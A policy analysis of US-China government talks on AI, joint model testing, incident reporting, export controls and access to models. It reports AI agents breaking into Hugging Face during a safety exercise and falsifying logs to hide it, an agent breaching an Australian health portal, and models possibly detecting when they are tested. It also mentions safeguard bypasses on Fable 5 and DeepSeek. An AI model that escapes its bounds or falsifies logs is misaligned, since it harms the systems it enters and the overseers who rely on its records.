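Other analysts think the main problem is that one side or the other does not want an agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless Washington applies heavy pressure through export controls.

Alvin Wang Graylin heard nearly the opposite in Shanghai. The Chinese people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises, and he calls this lack of trust "the binding constraint". He also thinks Washington has no political coalition that would sustain a technical arrangement. When the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run *China Daily* described the proposal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance,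 according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Britain's experience suggests that political will matters more than Asia Society allows, at least for joint tests. UK AISI cannot compel anyone either, yet it has tested models with CAISI and other members of the international network. UK AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could both download Kimi K3, run the same public hacking puzzles and compare logs. They already have the expertise and would need only their own governments' consent, not authority over Moonshot.

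Governments can also find the authority to act when they want to. In 2026 the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. CAISI's weakness is partly political, since the White House removed Burns and the centre's budget remains small.

Asia Society's argument is stronger when applied to shared thresholds. If testers in London and Shanghai both found that a model could take over a defended network, someone would still have to decide whether to restrict it, and goodwill between the testers would not give them that power. Better institutions would also help an arrangement survive a change of US president, which matters if Chinese partners doubt American promises.

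### Possible counterparts

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest technical candidate for a first joint test. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks, and its staff have worked with Inspect. However, it has a conflict of interest because it develops models and might also have to evaluate its competitors' models. A foreign partner could reduce this problem by choosing a model that neither side had built and keeping complete logs.

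CAICT is closer to the government and has tested many companies' products. Its first results for 2026 covered AI agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably, a weakness that Western institutes also test for. CAICT would be a good partner for influencing Chinese industry, provided it agreed to name the models it tested.

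The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance would be a more useful partner for agreeing on what to measure. Its director, Zeng Yi, helped to build CnAISDA, and the institute's ForesightSafety Bench covers risks such as AI agents acting on their own. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators still pay little attention to loss of control, so a test for it might interest Zeng's institute long before it interested a ministry. Tests for hacking or chemical misuse would have a better chance of official support.

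Singapore could organise the test if direct contact proved too sensitive. It has worked with BAAI, led the international network's multilingual exercises and sent delegates to the Shanghai conference in 2026. Its institute could give Shanghai and London the same open-weight model and puzzles, then collect both sets of logs. It could release the scores only when both laboratories had finished, so that neither could adjust its settings after seeing the other's result.

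Singapore could not make either government act on the findings. Both sides would also have to trust it with their logs, and a dispute over a bad score could damage its relations with one of them. Starting with older models and public puzzles would lower the stakes, but the scores would then measure the laboratories more than the dangers of the newest models.

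## Model testing in the US-China government talks, 2024 to 2026

Singapore could organise a test for laboratories in Shanghai and London, but only governments can order their institutes to take part or act on the results. The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024, with a gap of more than two years between rounds. Model testing comes up directly only once in the published accounts of these talks, in a speech US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 10 November 2026.

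### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each delegation described its approach to AI risks. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for global standards, with the UN as the main forum. Neither government's summary mentioned testing models.

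In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, which makes it a clearer agreement than anything from Geneva. But it concerns how armed forces make decisions, so a laboratory couldn't verify it by testing a model. Testers could measure how often a model recommends a nuclear strike in a war game, but even if it never did, that wouldn't show who has the authority to launch one.

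The two governments held no further round after Geneva while Biden was in office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the gap "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving. The gap also shows that an exchange of views doesn't by itself lead to further work.

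### The talks restart

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two delegations were discussing guardrails. He said they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such a protocol would probably have needed some testing, because a developer has to know what a criminal could do with its model.

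However, the White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. According to Xiao, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The evidence for the protocol is weaker, since it comes from Bessent's interview and later announcements do not seem to mention the protocol.

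The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the two sides held it as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman listed several trade topics, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but gave no details of the AI discussion and didn't mention any testing institute.

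This setting helps explain why Bessent, the Treasury secretary, speaks for the United States on model testing. In April he met the heads of major banks to discuss the risks from Anthropic's Mythos. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that he then helped shape the June executive order on voluntary review of advanced models. Because AI is part of the trade talks, officials can discuss it at regular meetings that already have both leaders' attention. But it is one item among many, and a dispute over tariffs could delay a meeting about testing models' hacking abilities.

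Trump and Xi met in Washington between 23 and 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results, and neither article mentions testing. Xinhua uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence".

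| Occasion | Announced by both sides | Announced by one side | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | US: concern about Chinese misuse. China: objection to US restrictions | Not mentioned |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None of note | Not mentioned |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Unclear; the US list of results omits AI | US: a protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Not directly |
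| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel | US: a shared term, "super intelligence" | None reported |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Not a joint statement | US: an expected exchange of testing practices | Yes |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human control of AI, in different words | US: human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | None reported |

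### What Bessent said about testing

Nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report on his prepared remarks carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same sentence appears in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

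Bessent's statement went further than any earlier public statement from the talks. He spoke as a cabinet member with the president's backing, and he was referring to testing before release, when a government can still ask a developer to wait. He also linked testing to "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which is close to language that Xi uses.

The commitment is small. Bessent described what he expected, and the Chinese announcements from September contain nothing similar. "Best practices" could mean a detailed account of how testers set up a hacking exercise, or a few slides on the value of independent review. People can easily read too much into the phrase. For example, an AI-generated summary above the Reuters report in The Straits Times says the dialogue "will share testing methods".

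Bessent warned in the same speech that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He seems to have meant the exchange as a way to manage competition, and a limited exchange would fit that purpose.

### What Shenzhen delivered

No public account of the Shenzhen meeting shows that the exchange took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and trade, Iran and oil shipping were also on the agenda. Bessent travelled with Trump, but news reports don't name a testing official from either country. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate November round. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's promise of an exchange by November as a reference to the leaders' meeting. If that meeting was the whole round, the two sides had very little time to explain how they test models.

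The two governments described the result differently. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers much more than the nuclear decisions in the Lima statement. Reuters' account of the interview does not mention model testing.

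The Chinese version is more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. Xi did not propose pre-release testing in the quoted passage, though it could count as a way to prevent those risks.

The commitment to the incident channel may have weakened since September, when the White House said the two countries had "agreed to establish" one. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, whose scope and operation were still unclear. The newspaper may just have chosen more cautious words, but neither government has published details that would settle this.

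In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control. But on 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

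Both leaders now say publicly that they want to coordinate on AI risk, but Trump has not given up the race. He also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, American officials could discuss how to test for dangerous abilities but would resist anything that slowed American companies more than Chinese ones.

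Bessent said in his interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials will probably hear that as an accusation, but both sides could examine the claim with a common test, since the weights of many Chinese models are public.

### From an exchange to an accepted result

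If American and Chinese officials hold the exchange that Bessent described, the Americans could explain how CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, and the Chinese could go through TC260's framework. Neither delegation would learn much from this, because both are already public, as is the guide to good testing from the international network of safety institutes.

Officials would learn more from each other by discussing what their governments have not published. US officials could describe what testers do with the 30 days of access that developers may give them before a release, and whether any result has led them to ask for a delay. Chinese officials could explain what the internet regulator checks for besides political content. Each side could also describe a test that went wrong. Neither country would have to change its methods to share this information.

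To develop a common testing method, the two governments would have to agree on a task and settings, probably using a public benchmark and an open-weight model. Their institutes would then run the test and compare logs. A meeting of senior officials from the Treasury and the Commerce Ministry is poorly suited to that work, and neither body has the testers for it.

Accepting each other's results is harder still, especially before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a doubtful American official can have the test repeated. Before that, only the developer and the institutes it works with have the model. Imagine that a Chinese laboratory finds that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended hospital network, and Beijing tells Washington. How much the Americans could do with the warning would depend on what the two sides had agreed earlier:

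- After an exchange of practices, they would know roughly how Chinese laboratories test, but not what this particular result meant.
- With a common method, they would understand the result but might suspect that Beijing had a political reason to report it.
- If they also had good grounds to trust the laboratory, they could warn hospitals the same day.

A report from Beijing that the model was safe would be harder to accept, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. So even a successful exchange of practices would leave most of the work on shared evaluation undone.

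### When one government should warn the other

The incident channel could produce a shared threshold sooner, because the two governments have to decide which events call for a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the US broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and technical staff would probably have to run the channel.

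Domestic reporting has to come first because governments usually learn about such incidents from companies. VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the company running the agents doesn't notice or doesn't report it, its government can't warn the other country. If only one country required companies to report, it would send most of the warnings and might soon resent that.

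Both countries have parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither set of rules was designed for communication between the two governments. An agent's escape from a test might also fall below the Chinese reporting thresholds if it interrupted no service, although AI researchers worry most about this kind of event.

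Experts expect different notification thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's trigger because the agents entered an American company's systems. It might also meet Chan's, depending on how the governments measured economic harm. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would not cover that breach because the portal was neither Chinese nor American, but an agent capable of it could probably breach a Chinese system too.

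Each trigger has a drawback. Suppose companies in the two countries detect 200 cases of unauthorised access a year, and four of them cause serious harm. A trigger based on access would give early warning, but it would produce up to 200 notices, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A trigger based on harm would produce only four notices, all after the damage. The governments could combine the two by having technical staff exchange brief notices about access and reserving urgent calls for harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

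Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, since silence could make the accident look like an attack, but much less reason to report an attack by its own intelligence service. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents, including those during model testing.

This threshold should be easier to agree on than a limit on what models may do. Crossing it would require sending a message rather than delaying a product, and officials would not need to agree on a benchmark to see whether an agent had entered a system. They would still have to define "autonomous", "unauthorised" and "serious", the sort of common terms that Liu Chong wants the two countries to settle first.

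It would also be a threshold for events that have already happened, so it wouldn't tell a developer whether to release a model. But a useful warning, like a good test report, would have to include the model version, the safeguards in force and what the agent had permission to do. The receiving government's testers might then try to reproduce the behaviour. If they compared their findings with the other side's, the two countries would be doing some joint testing without having negotiated it.

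Companies and intelligence agencies will worry about what such a message reveals. A full account of how an agent broke in could teach others how to carry out the next attack, but an outline may be too vague to help. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Whether the talks have reached their limit

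Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries can achieve. He argues that any talks on cooperation are complicated because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A leader has little wish to accept limits that might help its rival, and the rival doesn't want limits that would keep it in second place. VOA reports that McGuire still sees some value in dialogue because it can help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

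Xiao argues for practical cooperation despite the distrust. She accepts that the rivalry will continue and that neither government's actions have matched its words. Washington talks about shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for technical discussions but had not published an agenda by early September, so the suggested topics came largely from American proposals.

Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing, incident reporting and risk classification where frontier systems malfunction. She proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, which would suit the exchange Bessent described far better than a one-hour meeting between presidents. She also wants safe places, online or in third countries, where researchers can meet without fearing trouble with later travel or academic exchanges.

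She supports cooperation on testing but expects other subjects to move first. She considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising field for early cooperation, and thinks topics such as child protection and employment may be the least sensitive politically. Bessent's protocol against misuse, announced in May, would have belonged to the field she considers most promising, so its apparent disappearance is a poor sign for the more sensitive work on evaluation.

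Xiao also cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the countries need each other, because defenders reportedly contained the agent with help from an open model from Z.ai. The example is weaker than it looks because anyone can run an open model without asking its developer, so the defenders could benefit from Chinese work without any contact with China.

The two writers differ mainly on how much governments can do about the distrust. McGuire thinks the limit comes from how close the race is, which diplomats can't change. Xiao thinks governments could do more, for instance by not imposing new restrictions just before a round of talks. In November, the Trump administration announced new chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders met anyway and spoke warmly, but the published results contain no technical work of the kind Xiao wants.

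The record up to Shenzhen fits McGuire's view better. Before the summit, experts told VOA that it could count as a success if the two sides merely exchanged information about recent incidents and safety practices. Nothing published since then shows that they did. But the revived dialogue held its first session only in September, and officials may have exchanged more in private than they have announced.

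Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that success would depend on whether officials turned the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Xiao's smallest proposal, that each country name emergency contact points for AI in the relevant agencies, would be a start. The two countries could do this before agreeing on a threshold or a test.

Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to deal with the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. These trade issues will probably take up most of their attention, so any exchange on testing is more likely to depend on the officials who meet afterwards.

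## Access to models and test methods as an obstacle to joint testing

If American and Chinese officials exchange testing practices, as Bessent expected in November, they will have to decide how much each side's testers may see. In June 2026 the US government tightened its control over both tests and models by ordering a classified hacking benchmark and, ten days later, barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

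### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

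Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. A company can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the company and the government, receive it. Access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions, so American testers might be unable to tell a foreign institute much about what they found.

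The White House kept the finished framework private. The threshold is classified, and developers learn it only "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which tests American models before release, and to any future Chinese partner. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that open-source models are exempt. If so, the secret process applies only to models that foreign laboratories cannot download and test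 themselves.

### The ban on foreign nationals

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

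The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding, because all eight other models the company tried on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

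The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

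The episode shows how insecure a foreign tester's access can be. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the ban, as worded, covered its British staff too. The June order disclaims any licensing power, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore describes the new framework as "voluntary" in name only. A joint test with China that relied on a closed American model could end just as suddenly.

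### What a joint test would reveal

Testers can reveal more than a model's parameters. The table lists what a partner could learn from each part of a joint test and the main rules that restrict it.

| Part of the test | What a partner could learn | American restrictions | Chinese restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How to run, retrain or copy the model without its safeguards | The Commerce Department can require a licence for a named model | Few, once the developer has published them |
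| Safeguards | Which requests the filters catch and which they miss | Developers' confidentiality terms; nondisclosure conditions under the June order | Possibly secrecy rules, if the filters reveal censorship instructions |
| Task sets | Which attacks the testers know about and fear most | Classification; export licences for some hacking tools | Secrecy rules; official review before "important data" leaves the country |
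| Methods of drawing out dangerous abilities | How to make similar models more dangerous | Export controls on unpublished technology | Secrecy rules |
| Results and logs | Which attacks work, and text that could train another model | Classification and nondisclosure conditions | Secrecy rules; a ban on sending undisclosed software flaws abroad |

American export rules generally do not cover published software and research, so institutes can share ExploitBench or Kimi K3's weights far more easily than a private test. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have regulated where companies could store the closed weights of advanced models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, but the Fable ban showed that officials could still restrict a particular model without a general rule.

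Export controls may restrict the sharing of test logs even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Just Security points out that these controls can apply to a model's outputs, such as the text or code it produces. A log containing a new working attack might therefore need its own licence. Since 2022, American rules have also required licences for many exports to China of tools that create or control "intrusion software", and some automated hacking tests could fit that description.

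The rules are stricter for organisations on the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's register of foreign bodies that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. It added Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that March. BAAI helped found CnAISDA, so an American institute that shared an unpublished test with the whole network would probably break the law. The listing does not forbid Americans from talking to BAAI or running the same public benchmark.

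Chinese testers are also uncertain about what they can share. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and regulators decide sector by sector what counts as important. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A CAICT employee might not know beforehand whether a test report falls into either category, and has good reason to assume it does.

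Since September 2021, Chinese rules have barred researchers from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker of the product. If a model discovered a new flaw in a popular browser during a joint test in Shanghai, the laboratory could tell the browser's maker but not its own partner in London. ExploitBench largely avoids this problem because its 41 flaws are already public, which is a good reason to start with it.

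### Who can test whose models

Western institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without asking permission. In April 2026 CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran it on rented cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly (CAISI, 2026). It then ran nine benchmarks, including PortBench, its private programming test. DeepSeek could not see the private tasks or interfere with the answers.

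On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test, they scored 44 and 60 per cent. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI says that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its finding more credible, but DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench to check the result.

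A Chinese institute would find it much harder to do the same with Fable 5. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its services in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in China. Some Chinese testers score closed American models through public services, but they may have to go through an intermediary and risk breaking the developer's terms.

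They would also be testing a different system from the one CAISI tests. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST (2026), and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. When Fable's filter blocks a request, the service sends it to the older Opus 4.8, so a tester in Shanghai who gave Fable a hacking exercise could get a score that partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. The service notifies users of the switch, so the tester could exclude those answers, but would then have little left to score. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, so its staff could read the tester's private tasks.

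The asymmetry depends on whether a model's weights are public, and Western testers are also limited when they are not. CAISI and UK AISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their hacking tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Chinese laboratories can download OpenAI's gpt-oss and test it as freely as CAISI tests DeepSeek, but OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading models.

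### How Chinese officials and experts have answered

CAISI's early work gave Chinese readers grounds for suspicion. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also contains findings that would matter to a neutral tester. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A Chinese laboratory could check the DeepSeek figure, since the model's weights are public.

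In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy objects to the wider system rather than to any single score. Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that access to the leading models depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. Dong also argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" serve to protect particular companies and justify export controls, in addition to their other uses. The Fable ban partly supports the point about access, although it also affected America's allies.

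Dong acknowledges that, for Washington, a Chinese safety pledge is worth little without outside verification. Dong therefore proposes building ways to verify first and letting trust follow, as the Cold War powers did with seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections. Independent parties would run repeatable tests for abilities such as writing attack code. AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and outsiders would use cryptography to confirm those records without seeing the model's weights.

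The comparison with arms control has a weakness that Dong partly recognises. A seismic station in one country can detect a large underground explosion in another, but no instrument in Beijing can detect that a model in California has learned to take over networks. The developer has to give the tester access to the model, or at least run the test itself. Because models may detect when they are being tested, Dong also wants verification to be continuous.

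### Access and distillation

*Distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, gives American officials their own reason to refuse access. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that on 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and listed the models each had allegedly targeted. Asia Society lists distillation, hacking and intellectual property theft among the reasons AI and cyber operations are such a sensitive subject for the two governments.

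China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to learn from one another's models, and that Washington is politicising it to suppress competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. The ministry had already answered a more specific charge, that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, and these claims can't both be entirely true.

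Testing and distillation can look alike to a developer because both involve sending a model thousands of difficult requests and saving the answers. The records from a full test of hacking ability may be even more useful to a rival than ordinary answers. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens each, involve up to a billion tokens, including a detailed record of how a leading model plans an attack, makes mistakes and corrects them.

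In any joint test of a closed model, a rival would want to see the logs before accepting an unwelcome score, but the same logs are good material for training the rival's own models. An American developer could let Chinese inspectors read the logs on its premises without copying them, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Political content in the tests

China's checks before a public launch cover political content. The 31 risks in its standard fall under five headings: core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, on which the standard builds, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

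A combined score from such a test could mislead a foreign reader. A bank of 2,000 questions that a model should refuse might contain 1,800 about politics and social matters and 200 asking for help with hacking. A model that refused 98 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would score 92 per cent overall. It would look nearly safe, although it helped with most of the hacking requests. A common test set would need to leave out the political questions, or at least report their results separately.

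The Americans also test for political content. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and NIST listed this alongside the security findings. Beijing would not accept that part of the test, just as Washington would not accept a score for socialist values. In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, CAISI compared hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and kept censorship out of the capability scores.

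Separation is easy for hacking tests such as The Last Ones but harder for persuasion tests, because testers have to choose a subject to persuade people about. They could use neutral subjects, such as whether to buy a particular insurance policy, but testers may learn little about political manipulation from these.

Political training may also affect technical work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary cases and about 27 per cent of cases where the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. The company could only guess at the cause. A joint hacking test on a simulated network can avoid most of this problem by using invented company names and leaving out real places.

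### Designs that share less

A joint test need not share all five parts in the table. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge possible projects by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that research on how to verify claims about AI, and work on shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation. Designs for joint testing differ a good deal in how much they carry these risks.

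Each side can publish its test methods without giving access to its models, and the other can use what it likes. This already happens. CAISI used UK AISI's Inspect software for its programming and hacking tests of DeepSeek V4, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect for its own tests. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating attacks on safeguards. It would score an attack on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A Chinese developer could apply the scale to its own model without access to Fable.

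Anyone can read published test methods, so researchers will probably leave out their best techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities. Publication also provides no evidence about any particular model, because neither side has to show the other its test results.

Chinese and Western laboratories could run an agreed public test on identical copies of an open-weight model and exchange full logs. This would reveal no secrets about the model, since its weights are already public. Distillation would mostly cease to be a concern because anyone can already generate as many answers as they want. The logs would mainly expose the laboratories' own testing skill. If one laboratory got much more out of Kimi K3 than the other, the other could learn how from its logs, so each might hold back its best methods.

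Such a test can show whether the laboratories get the same score under the same conditions, which no pair of Chinese and Western institutes has yet publicly demonstrated. Testing only Kimi K3 could cause offence, since it would look like another American examination of a Chinese product. Including gpt-oss would help, but the result would provide no direct evidence about closed American models, which are the ones that worry Chinese experts.

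One option is for each institute to test its own country's closed models on the same agreed tasks and report the scores. The model weights stay where they are, but both sides see the tasks, and developers could then train on them. The scores are also reliable only if the institutes are honest, because an institute can lower a score through its choice of settings.

Random checks would catch some kinds of cheating. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 attempts and alters the logs of 10 to hide successful attacks. If its partner picks 20 logs at random after the laboratory has committed to the whole set, the partner has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one altered log, while the other 80 logs stay private. This assumes that the partner can recognise an altered log. Random checks would not catch a laboratory that made little effort to bring out the model's abilities, because all 100 logs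 would be genuine.

If a third country such as Singapore held the test tasks and logs, the two sides would not need to reveal their methods to each other, though both would reveal them to that country. The results would be stronger evidence than two separate domestic reports because the same people would test both sides' models.

Singapore's weak point as a go-between is access to models and tests. American export rules still apply when American technology passes through a third country, so Singapore could not freely pass a private American test to BAAI. If the unpublished framework limits sharing with foreign governments, Singapore also might not get a covered American model before release. It could still use open weights and public tests, but the two sides have less need of a go-between for those.

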